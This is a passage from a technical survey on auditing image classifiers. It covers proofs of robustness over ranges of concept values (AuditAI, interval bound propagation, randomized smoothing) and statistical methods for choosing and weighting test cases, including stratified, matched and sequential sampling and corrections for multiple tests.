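There has been less progress on concepts that are hard to learn. Abid and colleagues discard any concept that their linear model identifies with less than 70% accuracy, but this removed only 2 of their 170 concepts, and they don't compare concepts with classes. De Santis and colleagues' maps can show that the network fails to recognise a concept, but a person has to look at the maps to notice.

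Keeping explanations short is easier. UNBOX, the 2026 program that searches with words, reports only five words per class. But people can misread even a single concept. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, showed 33 people the decisions of a simulated AI system that judged whether railway scenes were dangerous. The system explained each decision with a set of similar image snippets. For a scene of children playing football beside the tracks, the snippets might all show children playing football there, or they might show children playing various games there.

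People rated the system lower when the snippets varied than when they matched exactly, and about as low as when every snippet showed the same wrong activity. Müller had expected them to value the variety as a sign that the system had learned what makes the scene dangerous. They did notice when the snippets showed the wrong position relative to the tracks. An auditor who presents a concept as a set of varied images should therefore also state what the images have in common.

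## Fourth approach: prove a bound over a range of concept values

The methods described so far all test a finite number of inputs, so they can miss one that fails. If a face classifier fails only at head angles between 17° and 18°, an auditor who turns each head in steps of 5° will test 15° and 20° and miss the fault. Steps of half a degree would reveal this fault but could miss a narrower one, and neither fault would change the average over all angles much. A proof avoids this problem by calculating limits that the classifier's output cannot exceed at any angle in the range, tested or not.

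An early version of this idea is AuditAI, a framework by Bharadhwaj and colleagues. They write each requirement as a unit test, a term that programmers use for a small check of one specified behaviour:

F(x, y) ≤ 0 for all x with e(x) ∈ S, where y = f(x)

Here x is an image, f is the classifier, e is an encoder that extracts the value of the concept from the image, and S is the range of values to cover. The auditor chooses F so that it is zero or negative whenever the classifier behaves as required. In their example, f detects glasses, and a positive output means that the person isn't wearing any. The encoder measures the head angle, S contains all angles below 30°, and

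F = −f(x) · f(x₀)

where x₀ is the same face looking straight ahead. If the two outputs are 2 and 0.5, F is −1 and the test succeeds. If they are 2 and −0.5, the answer has changed, F is 1 and the test fails. A user with a new photograph can measure the head angle and rely on the classifier only if the angle lies in S.

### One code for the classifier and the generator

Bharadhwaj and colleagues saw two obstacles to the obvious way of proving such a statement, which is to take a generator that can turn a face, calculate limits for every pixel over the whole range of angles, and carry these limits through the classifier. First, this needs a generator that can turn any face exactly as asked. Second, the pixel limits are far too loose. Because they treat each pixel separately, they allow images that mix pixels from different angles and don't show a face at all. An auditor might then be able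 to prove something only for turns of about 1°, which is of little practical use.

AuditAI therefore defines the range in a latent code instead of in pixels. An encoder compresses the image into this code, and both the generator and the classifier work from it. If certain numbers in the code control the pose, a range of poses becomes a range of values for those numbers, with the rest of the code fixed. The auditor only has to calculate limits for the layers between the code and the answer. The experiments used five simple layers, which took seven or eight hours to train on one graphics card.

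The full training loss has three parts:

L = L_task + γ · L_spec + δ · L_gen

L_task is small when the classifier answers correctly. L_gen is the generative model's loss, which keeps the code a meaningful description of images. L_spec is small when the classifier would still answer correctly in the worst case that the calculated limits allow, with the correct class at its lowest logit and every other class at its highest. The weights γ and δ set the balance between the three terms. Including L_spec makes training favour classifiers that an auditor can prove something about.

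### Calculating the limits by hand

The limits come from interval bound propagation, which follows a range of values through the network one layer at a time. Take a network with one input z, the pose number in the code, and two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, 2z + 3)

h₂ = max(0, z + 1)

The output is s = h₁ − h₂, and a positive s means no glasses. The photograph has z = 0, which gives s = 3 − 1 = 2. The auditor wants to know whether s stays positive when z varies.

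| Quantity | z between −0.5 and 0.5 | z between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 2 to 4 | 1 to 5 |
| h₂ | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 to 2 |
| Calculated limits for s | 0.5 to 3.5 | −1 to 5 |
| Values that s really takes | 1.5 to 2.5 | 1 to 3 |

The lower limit for s is the lowest h₁ minus the highest h₂. For the narrow range this is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which proves that the answer never changes in that range. For the wide range it is 1 − 2 = −1, so the proof fails, although s never falls below 1 in that range. The proof fails because the method pairs the lowest h₁, which occurs at z = −1, with the highest h₂, which occurs at z = 1, and no photograph can have both poses. In this network the proof works for ranges up to about 0.67 on either side of zero, but the answer doesn't change until z reaches −1.5.

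For larger layers, the same calculation uses the midpoint m and the half-width r of each interval. A layer with weights W and biases b turns them into a midpoint of Wm + b and a half-width of |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The network then applies its activation function, such as max(0, ·), to both ends of each new interval.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues used CROWN-IBP, a variant with tighter limits. CROWN methods bound each neuron with straight lines instead of fixed numbers, so opposing effects of the same input can cancel. Over the wide range above, both neurons are linear, so s equals z + 2. Its lower limit is then 1, and the proof would succeed.

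### The theorem and the specification sheet

The theorem concerns one image at a time. Let z₀ be the image's code, and let S contain every code whose chosen numbers differ from those in z₀ by at most ε. The theorem states that the auditor can generate a proof for verifying whether

c · z_K + d ≤ 0 for every code in S

where z_K is the list of logits and c and d express the requirement. For example, c can subtract the correct class's logit from another class's logit, so that a negative result means the correct class wins.

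This is slightly too strong, because limits on both sides of zero don't show whether the classifier meets the requirement. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the method may reject a classifier that does meet it, and describe this as erring on the side of caution. A successful proof therefore shows that the classifier meets the requirement for the codes it covers, but a proof may fail because of either a fault in the classifier or loose limits.

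The framework also produces a specification sheet with a general range for each tested number, so that users know what to expect for new photographs. The lower end is the mean of z₀ − ε over all the training images, minus one standard deviation. The upper end is the mean of z₀ + ε, plus one standard deviation. For example, if the pose numbers in the training images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and ε is 0.5, the range is −1.5 to 1.5.

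That range is a statistical summary and doesn't follow from the theorem. A new photograph with a pose number of 1.4 falls inside it, but no proof covers that photograph. The proof for a training image at 1.2 extends to 1.4, but only with that image's hair, lighting and other features. The formula also includes every training image, even those for which the proof failed. Users with access to the network could run a new proof for each photograph, but unless they knew the right answer, they could prove only that the classifier's answer is stable.

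### How much AuditAI could prove

Bharadhwaj and colleagues report the verified error, which is the share of test images for which they could not prove that the answer stays correct throughout the range. These include images the classifier gets wrong from the start, images it gets wrong somewhere in the range, and images for which the limits are too loose to prove it. The table gives the width of the range as a percentage of a reference ε, which is 2.0 for most tests and 0.02 for ImageNet.

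| Task | What varies | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays: pneumonia | Images of the same class | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Chest X-rays: edema (fluid) | Images of the same class | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Chest X-rays: fracture | Images of the same class | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Faces: glasses | Pose | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Faces: glasses | Expression | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
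| Towers: vegetation | Clouds | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Towers: vegetation | Brightness | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| ImageNet: 100 classes | Images of the same class | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.89 |

Every classifier except the one for ImageNet meets a requirement of more than 95% accuracy in the narrowest range, but none meets it at 50%. Only the tests on faces and towers vary a concept that a person could name. The other tests vary the code in whatever ways images of the same class differ.

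Each column shows results for a separate classifier trained for that width, which is why the verified error for expression falls slightly, to 0.56, when the range widens to 150%. When the researchers trained one classifier and tested it at every width, its verified error never fell as the range grew.

In the ImageNet results of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, AuditAI tolerates 20% larger changes, measured in pixels, than a classifier trained for pixel-based proofs, at the same verified error of 0.88. The proof therefore succeeded for only about 12% of the images. Their introduction incorrectly gives the advantage as 25%, at a "verified accuracy of 88%". The table above supports this reading, since even the narrowest range has a verified error of 0.20, which is an accuracy of 80%. A second comparison, at a verified error of 0.50, is more informative and shows an advantage of 17%.

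The researchers also tested whether the training helps with X-rays from another source. They trained on CheXpert, a collection of about 200,000 chest X-rays, and tested on 5,000 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. AuditAI detected pneumonia with an accuracy of 0.84, against 0.80 for the pixel-based classifier, and edema with 0.86 against 0.81. Each figure has a reported margin of 0.03 to 0.05, so the two classifiers' ranges overlap for both conditions. The researchers suggest that AuditAI did better because more of the new X-rays fell within its verified range. However, they report accuracy only for all 5,000 X-rays together, so the experiment doesn't show whether the classifier is more reliable inside the range than outside it.

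A proof over a wide range is of little use if most of the codes in it don't correspond to realistic images. To find how wide the range could be, the researchers showed online workers pairs of real and generated X-rays and asked which was real. Up to an ε of 1.0, or 50% in the table, the workers did little better than guessing. At 4.0 they were right more than 70% of the time, and the researchers advise leaving such ranges off the specification sheet. The researchers chose workers for their good record on the platform, not for medical knowledge, so an X-ray that passed this test could still look wrong to a radiologist.

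In another check, an existing pneumonia detector gave the intended label to 85% of the generated X-rays at an ε of 0.5, but to only 75% at 2.0. Some of the mismatches may be the detector's errors. But if a wide range includes codes that turn a healthy lung into a diseased one, the classifier should change its answer, and a proof that it never does would mean that it gets some of those X-rays wrong.

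### Pixels and concepts need separate proofs

AuditAI's proofs have the same logical form as pixel-based proofs, but they measure the distance ε in the latent code instead of in pixels. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) calls the pixel-based kind local robustness verification.

Neither kind of proof implies the other. Bharadhwaj and colleagues changed the brightness of tower photographs directly and checked whether images that AuditAI had certified were still open to attack through their pixels. Of 1,000 images, 96 were open to attack at an ε of 0.5 and 85 at an ε of 1.5. They consider this a sign of robustness. They used CROWN-IBP to identify the vulnerable images, so some of these may only be images for which the pixel proof failed. Even so, AuditAI's certificate does not guarantee safety against an attacker who alters pixels.

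*StyleAT* (2026) found a similar gap in the other direction. It attacked face recognition systems by making small changes to a generator's latent code, which mostly altered age, pose and lighting. Training the systems to withstand pixel changes raised or lowered their accuracy under this attack by only about one percentage point.

### Where the proof begins

AuditAI's proof starts from the latent code, so the auditor has to trust the encoder that produces it. An auditor who wants a guarantee for head angles up to 30° gets one for a range of values of a number in the code that seems to control pose. The published results give the width of that range as a value of ε, not in degrees. The number may also control something else, such as lighting, which is a form of cross-talk. When a person turns their head, other numbers in the code may change too, which would put the new code outside the proven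 range. Labels don't remove this uncertainty. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) points out that a model can learn a concept from human labels and still represent something other than what the concept's name suggests.

The shared code also restricts which systems an auditor can examine. Someone has to build the classifier on the generator's encoder and train it for the proof. An auditor could not have used AuditAI on the two smartphone apps that DeGrave and colleagues audited, because the apps' developers had already trained the networks in another way.

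### Proofs for classifiers that already exist

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, return to the route that AuditAI avoided. They place a generator G in front of a separate classifier C and calculate limits for the two together:

if ‖z‖ ≤ δ, then C(G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x))) = y

Here x is a real image with the correct answer y, and z controls how G alters the image, for instance by adding fog. The networks μ and σ adapt the centre and width of the range to the image. The auditor needs the classifier's weights but doesn't have to retrain the classifier.

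The generator's last layer makes the proof difficult because it usually has S-shaped activation functions, which straight lines fit poorly. Wu and colleagues begin with rough straight-line limits and look for a violation of the requirement. If they find one, they check whether the real network produces it. If it doesn't, they tighten the limits around that point and try again. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which covers the same method, adds that fitting every curve finely from the start was much slower.

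When the proof fails because of a real violation, the auditor can look at the image that caused it and judge whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. But a successful proof covers only images the generator can produce, and Wu and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two datasets of very small images. The problem is still used to test verification software. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a version in which the generator slants handwritten digits.

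*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the next year's competition and gives an idea of the scale researchers now attempt. One network has 138 million parameters, but its task is to withstand changes to pixels rather than concept values. One task with a generator uses networks of up to 68 million parameters and images of at most 64 by 64 pixels. The generator draws a vehicle at a requested distance, and the software has to prove that a second network estimates nearly the same distance from the image. The generator's input is the requested distance and four numbers for the surroundings, each within a small range.

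Another task, verifying a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera, comes closer to a proof about named concepts. The generator's inputs include the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error, so the proven range covers physical quantities rather than a code that someone has to interpret. Two other inputs, each between −0.8 and 0.8, represent changes in the surroundings. The guarantee still depends on the generator drawing the runway as the camera would see it from the given position.

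Computers also round their calculations, but many of these proofs assume exact arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues caution that when an output is extremely close to the limit, rounding can determine whether it counts as a violation.

### Trading certainty for scale

For larger networks, an auditor can replace the proof with a statistical guarantee. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, use randomized smoothing. They add random noise to a latent code many times, have an unchanged generator draw an image each time, and take the classifier's most frequent answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the two most frequent answers have probabilities p_A and p_B, the majority answer stays the same for every change in the code smaller than

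R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.13. The researchers estimate the probabilities from 1,000 noisy versions, so the guarantee holds with 95% confidence.

Their generator also has a layer in which each named concept is either on or off. By switching concepts at random instead of adding noise, they can certify that switching any combination of concepts, up to a certain number, will not change the majority answer. A limit on the number of switched concepts is much closer to what an auditor wants to know than a distance in a latent code. The method requires only the classifier's answers, so black-box access would be enough.

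The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the classifier's answer to a single image, which is what a user normally sees. Zhang and colleagues tested only generated images and acknowledge that real ones may give different results. On generated pictures of birds, they found that concept bottleneck models, which base their answers on concept scores, generally withstood less change to the code than a standard classifier. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model built on concepts is more stable.

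### Stating the requirement in words

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, did not use a generator. They examined an existing classifier of everyday images and stated requirements such as "if the answer is truck, wheels are more strongly present than ears". To measure how strongly a concept was present, they used CLIP, the image-text model that MONET was compared with. They fitted a linear map from the classifier's internal activations to CLIP's vectors, then compared each image's mapped vector with the vector for "wheels" or "ears". Because the classifier's last layer was also linear, standard software could check each requirement in a few seconds.

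The proof is valid only for "wheels" as CLIP represents the concept. Mangal and colleagues checked this representation on test images and found that most of the expected comparisons held. However, *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) tested three image-text models on which of two images was redder and found that the answers could contradict each other and the true order.

*Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) describes another method that works with words. A program translates the findings in an AI-written medical report into logical statements and checks whether the diagnosis follows from them under a set of clinical rules. This can expose a diagnosis that the stated findings don't support, but it doesn't check whether the findings match the image. Each check also covers only one report rather than a range of inputs.

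None of this work provides a sound replacement for AuditAI's general range. Mangal and colleagues first tried to prove their requirements for a box containing the activations of all images that the classifier called trucks. Many requirements failed, often because the box also contained activations that no realistic image would produce. Smaller boxes worked better, but every requirement for trucks held in only two of them, and each of those contained a single valid point. The researchers note that nobody knows how to describe the set of realistic images mathematically. An auditor can therefore prove a statement about the surroundings of particular images, but still has to choose those images.

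## Which cases are sampled, and how bias is controlled

Researchers disagree about whether auditors should use real or generated cases. Real cases reflect the conditions in which a system is used, but their concepts tend to occur together, and some combinations are missing. Generated cases can fill those gaps, but the generator determines which cases are produced, and nobody knows how often such cases would occur in a clinic.

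As the number of concepts grows, a set of real cases soon has few or no examples of some combinations. Seven yes-or-no concepts give 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so 1,000 images provide about eight examples of each on average. The images are usually spread much less evenly. If each concept appears in 20% of images, independently of the others, a given combination of four present and three absent has a probability of 0.2⁴ × 0.8³, or about 0.08%, which is less than one image in 1,000. The 29 combinations with more than four concepts present are each rarer still.

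The skin images that Rahman and colleagues used are an extreme example. Four of their seven concepts have three grades and the other three have two, which makes 3⁴ × 2³ = 648 combinations. Of these, 324 include a blue-white veil over the lesion. But the labelling model gave only 41 of the 33,126 images a veil score of 0.5 or more. Even if each of the 41 showed a different combination, 283 of the 324 would have no image.

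A generator can produce images of any of the 648, just as Balakrishnan and colleagues used synthetic faces to supply the short-haired, light-skinned women missing from their parliamentary photographs. But a classifier may treat generated images differently from photographs. The six main classifiers that Rahman and colleagues trained on ISIC 2020 distinguished real melanomas from real benign lesions with an AUC of 0.87 to 0.91. On generated lesions, their melanoma classifiers had an AUC of only 0.63 to 0.68. The researchers therefore present their results as responses to changes in concepts, not as a measure of diagnostic accuracy.

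### Choosing and reweighting the sampling frame

For a claim about a system in use, the natural sampling frame is a log of the cases it has handled. New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024), the city's rules require auditors to use historical data from the tool's use. Auditors may use test data, such as synthetic applications, only if there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result, and they must explain how they obtained the test data.

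Logs also have gaps. The city's rules don't allow auditors to infer an applicant's race or sex, so applicants who didn't state it are left out of that part of the analysis. An auditor may also exclude certain periods if the auditor discloses this in the report. If applicants who withhold their race differ from those who state it, the remaining log no longer represents the tool's use, however large it is.

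When the frame contains the right kinds of cases in the wrong proportions, the auditor can reweight them. The standard method is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which divides each result by the probability of selecting that case:

θ̂ = (1/N) · Σ Z_i / π_i

Here N is the number of cases in the population, Z_i is the result for sampled case i, and π_i is the probability that the sample includes that case. Rahman and colleagues give benign and melanoma starting points equal weight, although melanomas make up only 1.8% of ISIC 2020. Suppose pigmentation raised the logit by 2 for benign lesions and by 4 for melanomas. The equally weighted average would be 3, but the average for the collection would be 0.982 × 2 + 0.018 × 4, or about 2.04.

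Reweighting can't help with a combination that has no cases, and it works badly for one that has very few. If a single photograph has to represent 500 patients, one unusual shadow in it can change the result. The auditor also has to know or estimate the selection probabilities, but for most public image collections nobody recorded why a doctor took one picture and not another.

### Finding the imbalance first

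An auditor who knows which concepts occur together can plan the sample around them. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) presents a program that looks for imbalances in how concepts occur together, without needing concept labels. In ImageNet, for example, about 75% of the pictures of leatherback sea turtles show them on a beach and only 15% under water. A classifier trained on these pictures could learn to rely on sand, and a test set with the same imbalance would not reveal this.

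The program starts from the internal activations of CLIP, an image-text model. A small network called a sparse autoencoder converts these activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them close to zero. Because only a few numbers are active for any image patch, each tends to respond to one visual pattern, such as sand or a shell. A language model then names each number based on the images that activate it most strongly.

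For each class, the program determines whether a concept belongs to the object or to its surroundings. It covers up the concept's region in each image and measures how well CLIP still matches the image to the class name, then does the same with only that region visible:

necessity = average of (match for the full image / match without the concept)

sufficiency = average of (match for the concept alone / match for the full image)

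If the match is 0.30 for a full picture of a turtle, 0.20 with the shell removed and 0.27 for the shell alone, the shell has a necessity of 1.5 and a sufficiency of 0.9. A concept counts as a target if the average of its two figures is well above the norm for the class, and as context otherwise. The program flags a context concept as a bias if its average activation in the class is at least one standard deviation above the mean for all context concepts.

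On six labelled collections, the program's concept detection averaged an F1 score (which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found) of 0.72. Detection based on captions from two image-reading language models scored 0.58 and 0.43. On NICO++, a collection with planted links between objects and backgrounds, 73% to 74% of the images the program retrieved for a suspected bias contained it, compared with 60% to 67% for the best earlier method. In everyday collections, the program found an average of 2.45 bias concepts per class, including necklaces on mannequins and East Asian settings for bridegrooms.

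The average of 2.45 depends on the threshold. The program compares a concept with other concepts in the same class, not with the same concept in other classes, so it could flag blue sky in any class of outdoor pictures. A flag shows only that the images are unbalanced, not that a classifier has learned the imbalance. The program can find only what CLIP represents. Choi and Lim report weaker results for emotions and textures, and advise training a new autoencoder for medical images.

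Their last experiment is the most useful for choosing cases. They sorted the test images of each class into four groups by whether the target and bias concepts were each stronger or weaker than average in the training images. Across 34 classifiers, accuracy tended to be highest when both concepts were strong, followed by only the target, only the bias, and neither. Most images fell into the two groups with a strong target, so a random sample would contain few of the images that the classifiers most often got wrong.

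### How many cases are enough

If a classifier makes no errors in n independent cases, its true error rate could still be above zero. The 95% upper limit is the rate p at which a run of n correct answers would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 300 cases, p is 0.99%, and 3/n is a good approximation for large samples. Each combination of seven concepts receives eight images on average. For eight images, p is 31%, so eight correct answers are very weak evidence that the classifier is accurate. Lowering p to 1% for each of the 128 combinations would take 128 × 300 = 38,400 images, spread evenly. The cases also have to be independent. Ten photographs of each of 30 patients make 300 images but not 300 independent cases, because a classifier that gets one picture of a patient right will probably get the others right too.

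For a concept effect, the auditor needs the difference between two averages, and pairing makes this much cheaper. If scores have variance σ² and the auditor compares n cases that have the concept with n unrelated cases that lack it, the variance of the difference is 2σ²/n. If each case is instead compared with its own altered twin, it is

2σ²(1 − ρ)/n

where ρ is the correlation between the twins' scores. With a standard deviation of 2 logits and 64 cases on each side, the standard error is 0.35 without pairing. With pairing and a correlation of 0.9, it falls to 0.11, which would otherwise take 640 cases on each side. This is a strong argument for generated or edited cases, because few real lesions come with a twin. But pairing reduces only random error, so it does nothing about cross-talk.

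### Stratified sampling

In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the frame into groups, called strata, and draws a set number of cases at random from each. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, compare two ways of dividing up the sample. Proportional allocation gives each stratum the same share of the sample as it has of the frame. If the sample is a small part of the frame, the variance of the estimate is then

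(1/n) · Σ W_h S_h²

where W_h is the stratum's share of the frame and S_h² is the variance of the results inside it. Differences between strata no longer contribute to the error. Neyman allocation also takes more cases from the strata with more varied results, in proportion to W_h S_h.

Suppose 90% of images are easy, with an error rate of 2%, and 10% are hard, with an error rate of 40%, so the overall error rate is 5.8%. For a sample of 500 images, the methods compare as follows.

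| Method | Hard images in the sample | Standard error | Cases needed for the same precision as 500 random ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | About 50, by chance | 1.05 points | 500 |
| Proportional allocation | 50 | 0.91 points | 381 |
| Neyman allocation | 140 | 0.78 points | 280 |

Fogliato and colleagues tested these methods by estimating the accuracy of a CLIP model on many collections of images. They sorted the images into ten strata by the predicted chance that the model would classify each one correctly. Stratification needed about a tenth as many labels as simple random sampling on CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday pictures, and about a fifth as many on a collection of cars. It saved no labels on a collection of frames from a simulated environment, because the predictions there hardly distinguished correct answers from errors.

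Neyman allocation sometimes did worse than simple random sampling because it relies on guesses about how much the results vary within each stratum. The researchers recommend proportional allocation by default, and particular caution when the test images may differ from the training images.

These strata are meant for estimating overall accuracy. An auditor testing a claim about a concept should instead stratify by that concept, even if this makes the overall estimate less precise, because only this guarantees enough cases with and without the concept. For example, each combination of skin tone and ink could be a stratum. The auditor can then reweight the results to represent the whole sampling frame.

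### Matched sampling

Matching selects real cases that differ in one concept and are similar in the others. Rahman and colleagues used it to build training sets for control classifiers, each meant to learn one known concept, but an auditor could choose test cases in the same way. They first tried simply comparing the quarter of images that scored highest for a concept with the quarter that scored lowest. For the blue-white veil, the two groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in the veil score, because almost no image had a veil. They differed by 1.22 standard deviations in the blood vessel score, so a classifier trained to separate them would have learned more about vessels than about veils.

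For the matched sets, they took the images with high scores in random order. Each was paired with the most similar unused image from the low-scoring quarter that had the same diagnosis, where similarity meant the distance

d = √[Σ (a_k − b_k)²]

between the two images' scores for the other six concepts, in standard deviations. They normally kept a pair only if d was at most 0.5. The two sides then differed by 2.14 to 4.17 standard deviations in the chosen concept and by at most 0.158 in any other.

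Balancing the cases this way leaves out most of the data. When the researchers repeated the matching with scores from a second model, they found 154 pairs for pigment network, 190 for blood vessels and 109 for pigmentation among 4,518 training images. Each set of pairs contains between 5% and 8% of the images. These images are also unusual, because a lesion with strong pigmentation normally has other features that go with it. The researchers found only 37 pairs for regression structures, the dermatologists' term for areas where the lesion has faded, and dropped this test because their rule required at least 50.

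Matching, like regression, accounts only for measured differences. The choice between matched photographs and generated twins therefore depends on whether unmeasured differences are a greater risk than cross-talk, where changing one attribute of a generated image also changes others.

### Errors in the concept labels

Stratified and matched samples depend on accurate labels, and labelling mistakes distort results most for rare concepts. Suppose 50 of 1,000 images show a veil, and a labeller is right about 90% of the images with a veil and 90% of those without. The labeller will correctly mark 45 of the 50, but will also mark 95 images that have no veil. Only 32% of the marked images will show a veil, and any measured difference between marked and unmarked images will be about a third of the true difference between images with and without one. If half of the images had a veil, the same labeller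 would reduce the measured difference by only a fifth.

Having several annotators helps if they make different mistakes. If three annotators are each wrong 10% of the time, independently of one another, their majority vote is wrong in only 2.8% of cases. But if all three mistake the same shadow for pigment, the majority vote is no more accurate than one annotator.

Rahman and colleagues used a second labelling model to look for shared errors. When they checked each matched set with scores from the model that had not been used to build it, the two sides differed by up to 0.90 standard deviations in concepts that were supposed to be balanced. An auditor with only one set of labels would have missed this imbalance. The two models aren't fully independent, because both learned from the same collection of expert-labelled images and may have picked up the same errors. Labels from dermatologists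 who had no part in that collection would be a better check.

### Checking the generator and its starting points

Generated cases need further checks, such as checks on colour. Rahman and colleagues found that between 78.5% and 84.8% of their first test images had an average colour outside the range that covers 99% of real photographs. They traced this to the random noise from which a diffusion model starts, because the noise's average colour largely determined that of the finished picture. When they adjusted the noise so that each picture would match a colour drawn from real images, the share of outliers fell to between 6.6% and 13.3%.

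The correction mattered because the classifiers respond to colour. Changing only the target colour shifted the melanoma logit by 0.84 to 2.49 on average, depending on the classifier, while moving the pigmentation setting across its full range shifted it by 2.77. Without the correction, the audit would have measured responses to pigmentation in pictures whose colours the classifiers had hardly ever seen.

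A generator may also reproduce its training images. Such copies would add no new cases to an audit, and the classifier may have been trained on the originals. Rahman and colleagues compared each generated melanoma with the most similar real one and found none closer than the 99th percentile of similarity between real melanomas. This is reassuring, but ISIC 2020 contains three duplicate pairs of melanomas. Those six images are about 1% of the 584 melanomas, so they may have raised the threshold and made the check easier to pass. The generator was also trained on all the melanomas that the researchers used to test their classifiers.

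The starting points are a separate choice. For one of their artificial "typical" melanomas, the researchers set six of the seven concepts to the 90th percentile for real melanomas and the seventh, the veil, to the 98th. Each value occurs in real lesions, but hardly any lesion has all of them. Only 29 of the 33,126 images have a veil score that high. Images generated from these settings scored 139.7 on a standard measure of distance from real images, compared with 27.3 for images generated from the concept scores of actual melanomas.

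Even real starting images can bias an audit if the auditor selects them by their results. For example, DeGrave and colleagues' counts cover only lesions whose altered versions changed all five classifiers' answers, and may not hold for the lesions they left out. The auditor can avoid this problem by drawing the starting images at random from the frame and reporting every exclusion.

It also helps to run the audit from more than one set of starting points. In the 31 generated series in which pigmentation changed more than any other concept, Rahman and colleagues found an average effect of 1.98 logits from benign starting points and 2.30 from melanomas. The intervals overlap widely, so the choice of starting point made little difference here.

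### Sequential sampling

Auditors who pay for every label or query will want to stop as soon as the answer is clear, but an ordinary significance test has its stated 5% error rate only if they test once, on a sample of fixed size. If they test after every case and stop at the first significant result, they will eventually get one even if the concept has no effect. Arcuschin and colleagues avoid this by testing at planned stages, with stricter thresholds at the early ones, but other methods allow auditors to stop at any time.

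Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, treat the audit as a series of bets against the claim that a model treats two groups alike. The auditor starts with a wealth of K₀ = 1 and updates it after each pair of cases:

K_t = K_{t−1} · [1 + λ_t(a_t − b_t)]

For the skin-marking question, a_t would be the classifier's answer for the next lesion with ink (1 for an alarm, 0 for none), and b_t would be its answer for the next benign lesion without ink. The auditor has to choose the stake λ_t before seeing the two answers. With a stake of 0.5, the wealth grows by half if only the inked lesion triggers an alarm, falls by half if only the other one does, and otherwise stays the same.

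If ink made no difference, gains and losses would be equally likely and the wealth would stay at 1 on average. The probability that it ever reaches 1/α would then be at most α, by Ville's inequality. With α set to 0.05, the auditor can stop and report an effect when the wealth reaches 20, and the risk of a false alarm is at most 5% no matter how often they looked. Eight gains in a row would be enough, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6. Chugg and colleagues' method also works on data collected for another purpose, provided that a random procedure selected the cases, and it can monitor a system whose users change over time.

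In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) let the auditor choose each new group of cases based on earlier results. One of their tests divides, for each case, the probability of the result if accuracy were below the required level by its probability at that level. It then multiplies the ratios for all the cases together. If the required accuracy is 90% and the alternative is 70%, each error multiplies the total by 0.3/0.1 = 3 and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.778. Six errors in 20 cases give 3⁶ × 0.778¹⁴ ≈ 21.6, just past the limit of 20. The researchers report that their procedures sometimes reached a conclusion with as few as 20 observations.

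Searching for failures speeds up the audit, but the auditor will find more of them than a typical user would meet, so the sample can't be used to estimate average accuracy. A rejection also shows only that some sufficiently large group falls short, without necessarily identifying the worst one.

### Many concepts, many chances

Testing 50 concepts at the 5% level produces 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 false findings on average when none of the concepts has an effect. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. In their first runs, Rahman and colleagues tested 728 effects (seven concepts from four sets of starting points on 26 classifiers). Without a correction, they could have expected about 36 false findings if no classifier had responded to any concept.

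Instead of the Bonferroni correction, Rahman and colleagues used the more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one for which

p_k ≤ (k/m) · 0.05

and accepts that finding and all those before it. Suppose that the five smallest of 50 p-values are 0.0001, 0.0008, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004, and the rest are above 0.05. The limit for the fifth is 0.005, so all five count as findings, whereas only the first two are below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.001. The procedure keeps the expected share of false findings among those reported to 5%, which is adequate for a list of suspects. For a verdict that could take a product off the market, the stricter correction seems more appropriate.

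Neither correction covers tests that the auditor ran but didn't report. Cen and Alur warn that the problem grows when auditors reuse data or repeat an audit over the years, especially if nobody knows beforehand how many audits there will be. A correction also doesn't help if the test treats images as independent evidence for a claim about a whole type of model.

The usual remedy for selective reporting is to set the rules before seeing the results. Rahman and colleagues first required their audit to identify two known targets, and it failed on one. They reported the failure, traced it to the badly balanced veil groups, and wrote new rules for the matched sets. The audit passed under these rules. They note that they chose the new design knowing why the old one had failed, but not how the new one would turn out. Readers can take this into account only because the researchers published both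 results.

### The audit as a hypothesis test

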